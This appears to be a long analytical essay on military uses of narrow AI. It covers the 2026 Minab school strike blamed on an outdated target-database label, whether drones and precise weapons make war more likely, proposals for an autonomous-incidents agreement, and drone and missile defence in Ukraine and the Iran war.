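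Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 180. The UN mission and Amnesty, which both investigated the attack, count 156 dead, as does Etemad, and Airwars counts at least 157. Amnesty says more than 120 of the dead were children. Iranian officials gave higher figures in March. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives their count as at least 165 dead, and a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) gives it as 168 children. According to Channels TV (2026), Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, gave 168 as the total for pupils, teachers, staff and relatives, so the Reuters report probably counts adults as children. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) about 180. The lower figures are probably closer to the true toll, because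 three separate investigations reached almost the same number.

### An old label on a changed building

The school building once belonged to the IRGC naval base next door, which was a lawful target. Between 2013 and 2016, a new fence separated the building from the base, the watchtowers came down, and the school gained three entrances of its own for the public. Its asphalt yard had markings for a sports pitch, and its walls had blue and pink decorations. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, dates the separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016 and identifies a play area on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website or other online presence for years.

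The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps the US military's main target database, still labelled the building as part of the base. According to news reports of a preliminary military inquiry, officers at Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, used that label to set the coordinates and did not check it against recent images. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so outsiders cannot see its evidence.

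The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and GAO pointed out long-standing problems in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some of the American target data for Syria was already 10 or 20 years old. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises the Los Angeles Times investigation that reported these details.

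According to the same investigation, an analyst recorded the changes in Minab in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that was not connected to the official target database. Commanders never saw the note. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected its entry.

The New York Times reported that the images used for the strike were seven years old. If that is right, they dated from about 2019, when the school already had its own entrances and a play area. Newer images would have helped, but the old ones probably contained enough detail to show that the label was wrong.

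### Prompts, vetting and missing staff

The targeting software apparently warned its users that the information was old. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform alerted users to re-verify outdated intelligence, and that senior officials repeatedly ignored the alerts for "expediency". They said this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is the most damaging claim in the case, and it depends entirely on anonymous sources whose positions are also secret.

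American doctrine also includes an optional procedure, called target vetting, for checking whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

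The number of targets may partly explain the strike. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a Washington Post report that officials added hundreds of locations to the lists of possible targets in the weeks before the attack. It is unclear whether the school was among them. Officials had been preparing targets in Iran for several years, so the building may have been on a list from the time when it was part of the base.

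The Pentagon also cut its programme for preventing civilian harm, which was partly meant to tell commanders where schools, gymnasiums and large gatherings were. Members of Congress wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the cuts on 8 October 2026 (Office of Rep. Crow, 2026). Central Command's full-time staff for this work had reportedly fallen from more than ten to one, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had gone from more than 30 people to seven. These figures date from seven months after the strike, so more people may still have been in post in February. No public evidence shows that these offices would have reviewed the target in Minab.

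### What Maven did

American forces used Maven, which by then included Claude, to help choose targets in Iran. The Decoder repeats reports that the system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Officials described a smaller role for Claude to The New York Times (2026), saying it works with Maven and other software to pick out points of interest for intelligence officers but does not create targets directly. They thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the error in Minab and blamed a common human mistake.

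These officials were speaking in March about tools their own organisation had chosen. The investigation was at an early stage, and investigators were still considering whether the cause was a human failure, an AI-assisted mapping tool or both. Nobody has published a record of whether Maven proposed the school as a target, displayed the old label or had nothing to do with the strike. Even with such a record, the strike would be an unclear test of narrow AI because Maven included Claude.

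### The investigation the Pentagon has not published

By 5 March, American investigators already thought US forces were probably responsible. An anonymous official told the Associated Press, in a reconstruction published by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. The Pentagon gave the inquiry to a general outside Central Command. According to a CNN report in Egypt Independent, lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and that Central Command has kept it since. On 19 May the head of Central Command told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end".

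In July lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to withhold them until after the November midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). The elections have passed, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released anything. A Turkish report from Minab on 4 December still described the American findings as preliminary (Kalaycı, 2026, *Minab'daki Okula Yapılan Saldırı Tarihi Değiştirdi*). Kalaycı writes that Trump has accepted that old intelligence or a wartime mistake may have been the cause, while questioning the public evidence.

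The UN mission published its conclusions on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in the Minab strike and in one on a sports centre in Lamerd the same day (Naharnet, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, 2026). The investigators said US forces acted recklessly, according to a Reuters report carried by Ynet. The mission cannot bring criminal cases (CNA, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). Iran said in October that it was taking the case to international bodies and foreign courts (Voice of Vienna, *Iran says Minab school case goes to international courts*, 2026). In December, its state broadcaster reported a lawsuit (Press TV, *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice*, 2026).

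Just Security says a war crimes prosecution would probably fail, because nobody in the targeting chain seems to have known that the building was a school. It disagrees with the UN mission less than it appears to, because it mainly considers a different crime, intentionally attacking civilian objects. A commander could also be criminally responsible for consciously disregarding clear information about a violation. The prompts CNN described might seem to meet that test, but they apparently warned that the intelligence was old, which is much less specific than a warning about a school. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under American military law a more realistic charge. Sarah Yager of Human Rights Watch said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

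### Which change would have spared the school

People draw three lessons from the Minab strike. Some blame AI for causing or hastening the error, others blame old data and the people who relied on it, and some targeting experts want more automation. One way to compare these views is to imagine changing one step that led to the strike at a time, keeping the others as reported.

| Change | Would the school have been spared? |
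|---|---|
| Planners work without AI | Probably not, unless a shorter target list had given them time to check |
| The analyst's note corrects the database in 2019 | Almost certainly |
| Officers obey the prompts to re-verify | Probably, if they look at the images again |
| The civilian-protection offices keep their staff | Possibly, if those staff review this target |
| Software compares every target with public maps | Probably, if someone has to resolve the warning before the strike |

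Without AI, Central Command would still have had a database that listed the building as military. The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 also involved outdated location data, long before Maven existed. Just Security makes the narrower claim that Maven or a similar tool may have "laundered" the old label, so that it looked to officers like the result of fresh analysis. Automation bias would then make them less likely to question it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that the label passed through such a tool.

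The argument about speed is better supported. Suppose that 1% of the entries in a database are out of date and that checking each entry takes an analyst two hours. A list of 100 targets would contain about one bad entry and need 200 hours of checking. A list of 1,000 would contain about ten and need 2,000 hours, or two working weeks for 25 analysts. Software that proposes targets faster doesn't shorten the checks. If officers did skip them for expediency, AI could have contributed by making the target list longer.

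But the school was a fixed building beside a known base, and the United States chose when to start the war, so officers had far more time to check the target than they would have with a mobile missile launcher. They could have sent fewer missiles on the first day, or left out every target whose entry was several years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The evidence therefore fits the second explanation best, because the wrong label was older than the AI and people had several chances to correct it.

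The proposal for more automation is still good. Software could look up each target's coordinates on a public service such as Google Maps and alert a person if the military and public labels disagreed. Just Security reports that public mapping data already showed the school, so such a check would probably have flagged it. The check needs no machine learning, since it mostly compares two lists. Connecting the analyst's tool to the target database would also be ordinary software work.

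A map check could also produce many false alarms. An IRGC office on a busy street may have a school next door, and a rival could list a barracks as a school to protect it. The software therefore shouldn't remove targets by itself. If it flagged 5% of 1,000 targets, analysts would have 50 to review. At two hours each, that is about 100 hours of work, which is manageable before a planned attack.

The greater difficulty is that officers had reportedly already bypassed prompts. Another warning they could dismiss might not have helped, but software that withheld the coordinates until a named person had examined a recent image probably would have. Commanders may resist such a rule because it would slow them down, and it would also require people to examine the images. Shanahan described targeting as a dying career field after two decades of counterterrorism, and said that as early as 2017 he could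 hardly fill targeting jobs.

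## Whether precise and uncrewed weapons make war more likely

Fewer deaths per strike do not necessarily mean a lower risk of catastrophe, because a government could kill fewer people in each attack and still start more wars. Supporters of precise weapons often assume the link, but three arguments might support it: accurate conventional weapons can replace nuclear ones, fewer dead civilians mean less pressure for revenge, and a government that loses a machine has less reason to retaliate than one that loses a crew. The main objection is that leaders use force more often when they expect little loss and few civilian deaths.

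### Replacing nuclear weapons with accurate ones

Cold War planners wanted huge explosions partly because their bombs and missiles often landed far from the target. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows only with the cube root of its power. A weapon that lands ten times closer therefore needs a thousandth of the power, so 10 tons of explosive can destroy a target that would otherwise take 10 kilotons. If it lands three times closer still, it needs only about 370 kilograms, which fits in a single large conventional bomb. Narrow AI can supply some of this accuracy, for example by matching a missile's camera images to a stored picture of the target when an enemy jams satellite navigation.

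In a war between great powers, precise weapons could let leaders destroy an air base without using a nuclear bomb. But this lowers the risk of nuclear war only where they would otherwise have considered using one. Nobody was considering that in Somalia, and for most precise strikes the alternative is ordinary bombs or no attack.

An opponent with worse conventional weapons may come to depend more on its nuclear ones. During the Cold War, NATO was prepared to use nuclear weapons first if larger Soviet armies were winning a war in Europe. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz suggests that Russia, which sees itself as conventionally weaker than the United States, may now rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a conflict. Better American conventional missiles could thus make the United States less likely to use nuclear weapons but Russia more likely to, especially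 if the missiles also threaten Russia's nuclear forces.

### Revenge and the Belgrade bombing

The argument about revenge has some support from psychology. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites experiments in which anger made people more willing to take risks to avenge a harm. In Lin-Greenberg's own war games, American players who wanted to retaliate looked for targets where a strike would kill few people, because they expected a smaller reaction. One team chose aircraft hangars. These choices show what the players believed about revenge, but not how an enemy would behave.

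The American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999 shows that a strike can be serious even when it kills few people. A B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs, which landed where planners had aimed them and killed three people. The intended target was the Yugoslav arms agency, a few hundred metres away. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that July that his agency had proposed the target and had used a badly flawed method to work out its location from street addresses.

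NATO had made deadlier mistakes in the same campaign. In April its aircraft had killed about 70 refugees in a convoy in Kosovo, but that did not cause a crisis between nuclear powers. After the embassy bombing, crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing, and protesters set fire to the US consul's residence in Chengdu. President Bill Clinton apologised publicly, but China's president, Jiang Zemin, did not take his call for days. China suspended military contacts and arms control talks, so the two governments lost some of the channels they would have needed if the crisis had got worse.

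The bombs' accuracy also made the American explanation harder to believe. An unguided bomb can easily miss by a street or two, but many Chinese officials and citizens could not accept that the world's most advanced air force had hit an embassy with five guided bombs by mistake. AI could add to this problem, because the better a country's targeting software is supposed to be, the less likely a rival is to believe that a strike was an accident.

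### War games about a lost aircraft

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The crew may explain the difference, but so might many other differences between the two events. Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT and a US Air Force reserve officer, designed war games in which only the type of aircraft varied.

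He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team played an American planning cell helping Dakastan, a fictional ally in a territorial dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. For four teams, the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. For the other three, it was a crewed MC-12, and all four people on board died. The teams had 30 minutes to recommend a response.

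| What the teams did or discussed | Lost a drone (4 teams) | Lost a crew (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a military operation to recover wreckage or remains | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Expressed a desire to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

Some players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." But the teams that lost a drone still wanted to respond, and they proposed diplomatic protests, a show of force and another reconnaissance flight. One team planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threaten to strike if Katunia fired again. That plan avoided immediate retaliation but would have put American crews within reach of the same missiles.

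Seven teams is a very small sample. If three of them would have recommended strikes whatever they had lost, there was a 1 in 35 chance that those three would be the teams that lost a crew. So losing a crew probably made teams more likely to recommend strikes, but how much more likely is uncertain. Even if half of all such teams would recommend strikes over a lost drone, all four teams that lost one would hold back about 6% of the time. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued.

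Nobody played Katunia, so the games ended with the first American response and could not show whether a war would follow. The players also had military backgrounds, whereas civilian leaders would make the final decision. The players were responding to the loss of a Predator, which a person flies by remote control. In MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, Lin-Greenberg asks how things will look when drones are more autonomous.

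Much of the later evidence comes from the same researcher. Lin-Greenberg's *The Remote Revolution* (2025) uses war games, surveys and historical cases to argue that drones make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. At Boston University in February 2026, he presented the same contrast between the teams, according to Vercesi's report, also titled *The Remote Revolution*. An older survey by other researchers provides a partial check.

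### How cheap force changes behaviour

Drones are easy to send into combat because they are relatively cheap and carry no crew. A Predator cost just over $4 million, while an MC-12 cost $17 million and carried four people. Critics feared early on that drones would make leaders too willing to fight. *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, by James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke, notes that this fear rested largely on anecdotes, theory and a handful of opinion polls.

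The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tested the idea in 2016 with an online survey experiment, described in *Drone Proliferation and the Use of Force*. In it, 259 Americans read about a territorial dispute. Half read about drones and half about crewed aircraft.

| Share who approved of each action | Drone | Crewed aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Sending their own aircraft into the disputed area | 52% | 42% |
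| Shooting down the rival's aircraft there | 72% | 45% |
| After losing an aircraft, shooting down the rival's next one, crewed or not | 23% | 64% |

These are opinions, but treating them as probabilities shows how the effects combine. A dispute would then lead to a shootdown 37% of the time with drones and 19% with crewed aircraft. It would lead to a retaliatory shootdown 8.6% of the time with drones and 12.1% with crewed aircraft. Drones would therefore roughly double initial shootdowns but cut retaliatory ones by nearly a third. That reduction in retaliatory shootdowns would disappear if cheap drones led states to fly about 40% more missions.

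The result may not hold in every country. CNAS also surveyed 656 people, many with military or drone experience, and they answered much like the American public. But among 263 people in India, support for retaliation did not differ by a statistically significant amount between drones and crewed aircraft, and they were much more willing than Americans to retaliate over a drone. The researchers suggest that long experience of clashes with Pakistan may explain this. If people retaliated as readily for a drone as Americans did for a crewed aircraft, drones would double the number of retaliatory attacks as well as the number of first shots.

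Lin-Greenberg accepts that drones create a "moral hazard", meaning that leaders take more risks because they lose less if an operation fails. In a separate war game, he found that players were more likely to shoot down a rival's aircraft if it was a drone. His argument that drones encourage restraint therefore applies only after a confrontation has begun, and he allows that there may be more confrontations.

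Recent incidents in Europe fit this pattern. In 2025, NATO countries typically tried to shoot down Russian drones that entered their territory. When three Russian fighter jets flew into Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them but did not try to shoot them down.

On 11 November 2026, NATO jets twice failed to shoot down a drone over Lithuania, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). Fragments of one of their missiles landed in a rural district. Officials did not yet know what type of drone it was, and one said it might have been disrupted during a large Ukrainian attack on Russia that night. Pilots would probably want to know more before firing at an aircraft with people inside.

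Nine days later, two Russian missiles and a suspected drone came down in Poland. PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reports that Poland's prime minister called the incident a likely provocation timed to coincide with European military exercises. A few days after that, Polish forces had permission to shoot down another Russian drone but held fire when it turned east, according to Vivdych (2026) in *Kh-101s, a helicopter, and drones*. None of these incidents started a war between NATO and Russia, but they happened within a very short period.

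Evidence from Iran is harder to interpret. Iranian forces shot down at least two American MQ-1 drones in September 2026, according to officials quoted in CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days*. *Iran Says It Shot Down Another US MQ-1 Drone* (DeCamp, 2026) notes that the United States was blockading Iranian ports at the time. The two countries had fought a war that year, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how states at peace react to losing a drone.

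In June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack rather than a military strike, and President Donald Trump said it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had been on board.

### When more conflicts cancel the gain

Whether restraint in each crisis outweighs a larger number of crises depends on two quantities. If there are *n* limited conflicts and each has an independent chance *p* of becoming a great-power war, the chance of at least one such war is

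1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For small risks this is roughly *n* × *p*. The figures in the table are illustrative, since nobody knows the real chance for any type of conflict.

| Limited conflicts | Chance that each becomes a great-power war | Chance of at least one great-power war |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 1% | 18.2% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 7.7% |
| 10 old and 10 new | 0.4% for the old, 1% for the new | 13.1% |
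| 10 old and 10 new | 0.4% for the old, 0.01% for the new | 4.0% |

Precise and uncrewed weapons reduce the overall risk of catastrophic war only if the drop in risk per conflict outweighs any increase in the number of conflicts. If the number of conflicts doubles, the risk in each has to fall by about half to keep the overall risk the same.

The last two rows show that the total risk also depends on which conflicts are new. Leaders may have avoided some confrontations, such as flights close to a nuclear-armed rival's border, because they were too dangerous for a crew. If drones make those confrontations common, the total risk can rise even though the older conflicts have become safer. But if the new conflicts are mostly strikes on insurgents far from any great power, they add almost nothing to the risk of a great-power war. The increase in American strikes in Somalia after Maven arrived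 is serious for civilians there but probably belongs in this group.

The formula also leaves out any effect of one conflict on the next. Lin-Greenberg expects states to respond more strongly to attacks on their drones as losses mount, and to do so sooner if they have few drones. If so, the twentieth incident between two rivals could be much more dangerous than the first.

His war games show that *p* probably falls when a machine replaces a crew, at least early in a crisis. They do not show by how much, because a recommendation to strike one missile site is still far from a great-power war. The frequency of conflict is easier to measure, but many other things affect it, including changes of government and looser rules for using force. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the total risk has gone up or down.

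### An agreement on autonomous incidents

States could lower the risk per encounter by agreeing on how uncrewed systems should behave. Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in a CNAS report (2021). They modelled it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union restricted dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and arranged regular consultations.

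Autonomy makes incidents harder to interpret. If an autonomous boat fires on a foreign ship, the other government has to work out whether leaders ordered the attack or the software failed. If the boat has lost its radio link, its owners may be unable to call it back even after agreeing to a ceasefire. Horowitz and Scharre propose that states share information about autonomous systems they send into disputed areas, follow common rules when those systems meet, and possibly set up a hotline for incidents.

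CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) recommends rules about things others can check, such as a drone's position, speed, markings and broadcast signals. It advises against relying on promises about whether a person is in control or when the drone will return fire, because outsiders can't verify them.

Existing rules leave a gap for uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and then struck it, and the drone was lost. *Uncrewed but Confident* (Shugart, 2024) points out that the pilot's actions would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the American aircraft had been crewed. But CNAS doubts that a new agreement would have prevented the collision, because a state can choose to break such rules.

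The older agreements had useful but limited effects. The Incidents at Sea Agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions, though Soviet warships still bumped American ones in the 1980s. Horowitz says the agreement lowered the risk of accidental conflict "mildly". Border agreements between India and China did not prevent deadly fighting in 2020, but they may be why the soldiers used fists and clubs instead of guns.

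Some rules could undermine the restraint that uncrewed systems make possible. A state might declare that its autonomous ships will never shoot first but will always shoot back. If every state did this and the software worked, no machine would start a fight. But the return fire could kill an attacker's sailors, and Lin-Greenberg's teams showed restraint over the drone because nobody had died. Markings that identify a vessel as autonomous could help a rival avoid misunderstandings, but the rival might also learn from them that it can fire on the vessel without killing anyone.

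States may abandon the rules if following them becomes too great a disadvantage. In the First World War, submarines had to surface to follow the old rules for attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Horowitz expects an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems to work best in peacetime. CNAS warns that either side might set it aside in a crisis, and might even treat the other's violations as a reason to escalate.

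The proposal is at an early stage. The philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge gave CNAS $100,000 to study it. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* reports that a participant in the resulting workshop estimated that people had spent more hours on such measures that day than on all previous days combined.

The United States and China already have a channel they could use. Their officers met in Hawaii in May 2026 and reviewed how well both sides were following existing rules for encounters at sea and in the air (Jiang 2026, *China, US militaries highlight value of good communication*). Breaking Defense reports that experts in a CNAS war game concluded that the United States should adopt rules for its own uncrewed systems even if China refuses or cheats. Such rules would have little downside and could prevent some accidents, such as a collision between a warship and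 a drone boat. They would not stop leaders from using drones more often, and they would not have covered the Belgrade bombing, in which a crewed aircraft hit its assigned target.

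## Shooting down drones and missiles

Defending against drones and missiles looks like the safest military use of narrow AI, because shooting them down usually kills nobody. Such a defence can save thousands of lives in a city, but extending it to a whole country is more troubling because a rival may see this as an attempt to take away its second-strike capability.

### Six steps to an interception

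A defence system has to detect an object, classify it, track it, assign an interceptor, fire, and assess the result. Software can help at every step, but a cheap propeller drone poses different problems from a ballistic missile, which burns its motor for a few minutes and then coasts along an arc to its target.

| Step | Cheap drones | Ballistic missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Filter birds and traffic out of radar, camera and microphone data | Pick out the heat of a motor from natural sources |
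| Classify | Match the sound, shape or movement to a known type | Separate warheads from decoys and debris |
| Track | Join reports from many cheap sensors into one path | Follow missiles that manoeuvre |
| Assign | Pick the nearest free crew, and save costly missiles for harder targets | Predict the impact point, and ignore missiles heading for empty ground |
| Fire | Steer an interceptor drone over the last few hundred metres | Guide the interceptor in its final seconds |
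| Assess | Check on video that the drone fell | Decide from radar whether to fire again |

Much of this automation is older than machine learning. The American Patriot and Aegis systems have been able to engage targets automatically since the 1980s, using rules that engineers wrote. Once a ballistic missile's motor stops, its path follows known physics, so a trained model can add little to the tracking. Machine learning can help more with drones, because they are small, come in many types and fly low among other objects.

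Better assessment can also make a limited stock of interceptors last longer. Suppose each one hits its target 80% of the time. A crew that fires two at once at each of 100 missiles will stop 96 and use 200 interceptors. A crew that fires one at each, checks the results and fires again only at the 20 it missed will stop the same number with 120. This works only if there is time for a second shot, which there often isn't near the end of a ballistic missile's flight.

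### How many get through

Leakage is the share of incoming drones or missiles that get through a defence. If a defence has *n* independent layers and layer *i* stops a share *p*ᵢ of what reaches it, leakage is

*L* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

If two layers of defense each stop 80% of the drones that reach them, 4 of every 100 drones get through (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). A third layer that also stops 80% would cut that to fewer than one.

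The layers are rarely independent. If both depend on one radar network that fails in 5% of attacks, and each still stops 80% of the drones that reach it on average, the average share that gets through both rises from 4% to about 7%. That average includes the worst case, in which the radar fails and all 100 drones get through.

Each layer can also engage only a limited number of targets at once. In the table, each layer can engage 100 targets and stops 80% of those it engages. If more than 100 reach a layer, it picks which ones to engage at random.

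| Attack (illustrative) | Real drones that get through |
|---|---|
| 100 drones | 4 |
| 200 drones | 40 |
| 100 drones and 100 decoys that look identical | 20 |
| The same, but software discards 90% of the decoys | About 5 |
| The same, but it also discards 5% of the real drones | About 10 |

Doubling the size of the attack multiplies the number of drones that get through by ten. Past 180 drones, both layers of defense are at capacity, and every additional drone gets through. Good classification can offset most of the effect of decoys, but the defenders won't shoot at a real drone that the software mistakes for a decoy.

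Decoys work best in space, where a balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path because no air slows the balloon. They separate when they reach the atmosphere, but by then an interceptor has only a short time to act and can protect only a small area. Training an AI to tell them apart is also difficult, because an enemy will not share recordings of its best decoys.

Interceptors are also expensive. One interceptor for THAAD, an American defence against ballistic missiles, costs about $12.7 million, according to Arms Control Wonk, a blog on nuclear weapons. JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties with Israel, estimates in *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025) that Iran fired 574 medium-range missiles at Israel in June 2025, at a total cost of between $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion. That is roughly $2 million to $11.5 million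 per missile, so a defender who fires two THAAD interceptors at each one spends between two and thirteen times as much as the attacker.

The comparison slightly understates the value of defence, because the lives and property lost when a missile hits a block of flats are worth far more than $25 million. A rich country may gladly pay that much, but money doesn't produce interceptors quickly. The United States used at least 39 THAAD interceptors in that 12-day war, when it was making 12 a year and planned to buy 32 the year after.

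### What Ukraine's figures show

Ukraine has more experience defending against cheap drones than any other country. Russia's main long-range drone is the Shahed, an Iranian design that flies to a set target and explodes. A Shahed costs tens of thousands of dollars, while a Patriot missile costs about $4 million. So Ukraine increasingly relies on interceptor drones, which cost a few thousand dollars and ram the Shahed or explode beside it.

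Ukraine's interception rate rose from 80.2% in December 2025 to 90% in March 2026 (Kossov, 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*). The share of targets that got through halved, from about 20% to 10%, while Russia was attacking more often (Ruitenberg, 2026, *Ukraine claims near-90% air-defense success in March as attacks increase*). The defence ministry credits new air defence systems and improvements to proven ones. These could include AI, but the ministry does not say how much of the gain came from it.

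Russia then sent faster drones. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes a year in which Russia stepped up its attacks with both ordinary and jet-powered drones while Ukraine developed interceptors. On 30 September, Ukraine stopped a record 84% of the jet-powered drones, according to *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026). In one week in November, it stopped 77% of them, compared with 91% of other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

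That week Ukraine failed to shoot down 255 jet drones and roughly 70 others, which implies that Russia launched about 1,100 jet drones and 780 others. If Ukraine had stopped the jet drones as often as the others, about 170 drones would have got past instead of 325, so Russia nearly doubled the number by changing the engine. The percentages come from Ukraine's General Staff, which has an interest in reporting success, and some of the drones it missed may have crashed without hitting anything.

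The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026) counts 408,000 drones hit in less than ten months. A government technology agency checked a video of each hit, which is good evidence that the hits happened. But only about 35,000 of the drones were Shahed types, and most of the others were smaller aircraft of the kind that troops meet near the front. The count also leaves out drones that nobody hit, so it gives no interception rate.

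The performance of individual crews suggests that software is not the main constraint. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* reports that a review of more than 300 air force crews flying interceptor drones found that over half had not shot down a single attack drone during the year. Some may have been in places where few Shaheds flew, but if success depended mainly on automatic guidance, more of these crews should have had at least one. Good positions, skilled pilots and prompt radar data probably matter more. Communications also matter. Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) warns that faults in the Starlink satellite internet service threatened Ukraine's progress against the jets.

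### What stopped Iran's missiles

The 2026 Iran war tested defences against ballistic missiles on a larger scale than any earlier war. The head of US Central Command told Congress in May that American, Israeli and Arab forces had together intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to TWZ's *Army Downed More Than 1,400 Iranian Missiles And Drones During Epic Fury*. A Fox News report carried by radio station WHMI puts the interception rate above 90%. The result was similar in June 2025, when about 57 of Iran's 574 missiles, or 10%, hit populated areas of Israel.

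JINSA attributes the high interception rate in 2026 to early warning, radar coverage shared by several countries, and US forces moved to the region before the war. Attacks on Iran's launchers probably also helped by reducing the number of missiles that arrived together. Nobody has published a comparison of interception with and without machine learning, so AI's share of the success could be large or close to zero.

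Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the US Army's missile defence forces, asked for systems that move data quickly from top-secret networks to less secret ones, so that crews can engage targets faster. His request suggests that software could help, but the obstacles are mostly permissions and incompatible computers, which a better image classifier would not fix.

The defence used up interceptors very quickly. TWZ cites these estimates of American stocks from CSIS.

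| | Before the war | At the ceasefire of 8 April | 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | About 2,300 | 1,030 | 759–827 |
| THAAD | 452 | 232–262 | 234–278 |

The United States had used more than half of its Patriots in less than six weeks. With two fired at each incoming missile, 250 THAADs could engage 125 missiles, fewer than a quarter of the number that Iran launched in June 2025. Some allies were worse off. The Jerusalem Post reports JINSA estimates that Bahrain may have used 87% of its Patriots, and Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates about 75% each. The United States also fired a far larger number of advanced interceptors in defence of Israel than Israel did, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. bears brunt of Israel's missile defense, Pentagon assessments show* (2026).

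Park warns in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* that low interceptor stocks may force commanders to take more risks with each interception and leave the United States less ready for a war with China. A successful defence in one region can therefore weaken deterrence in another. In this situation, software that avoids wasted shots would be worth more than software that raises the hit rate by a few points.

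Defences like these can also reduce the pressure to escalate. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, which stopped nearly all of them with American and Arab help. Few people were hurt, and Israel answered with a small strike. Its leaders would have found it much harder to hold back after hundreds of deaths. But a government that expects its defences to work may be more willing to start a war, as Israel did in June 2025. We can't tell from one country's behaviour which effect is stronger.

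### When defences hit the wrong aircraft

A false alarm in air defence can kill a friendly crew or a plane full of passengers. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew on the ground had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The jet's identification signal had apparently failed.

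Coalition flights far outnumbered missile attacks, which made such errors likely. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted in a 2005 review that Patriots had faced nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. If software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks.

People and machines have failed in different ways in the best-known cases.

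| Incident | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 (290 dead) | The American ship's computer showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was diving at them |
| Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003 (3 dead) | The software misclassified friendly jets, and crews accepted its answer |
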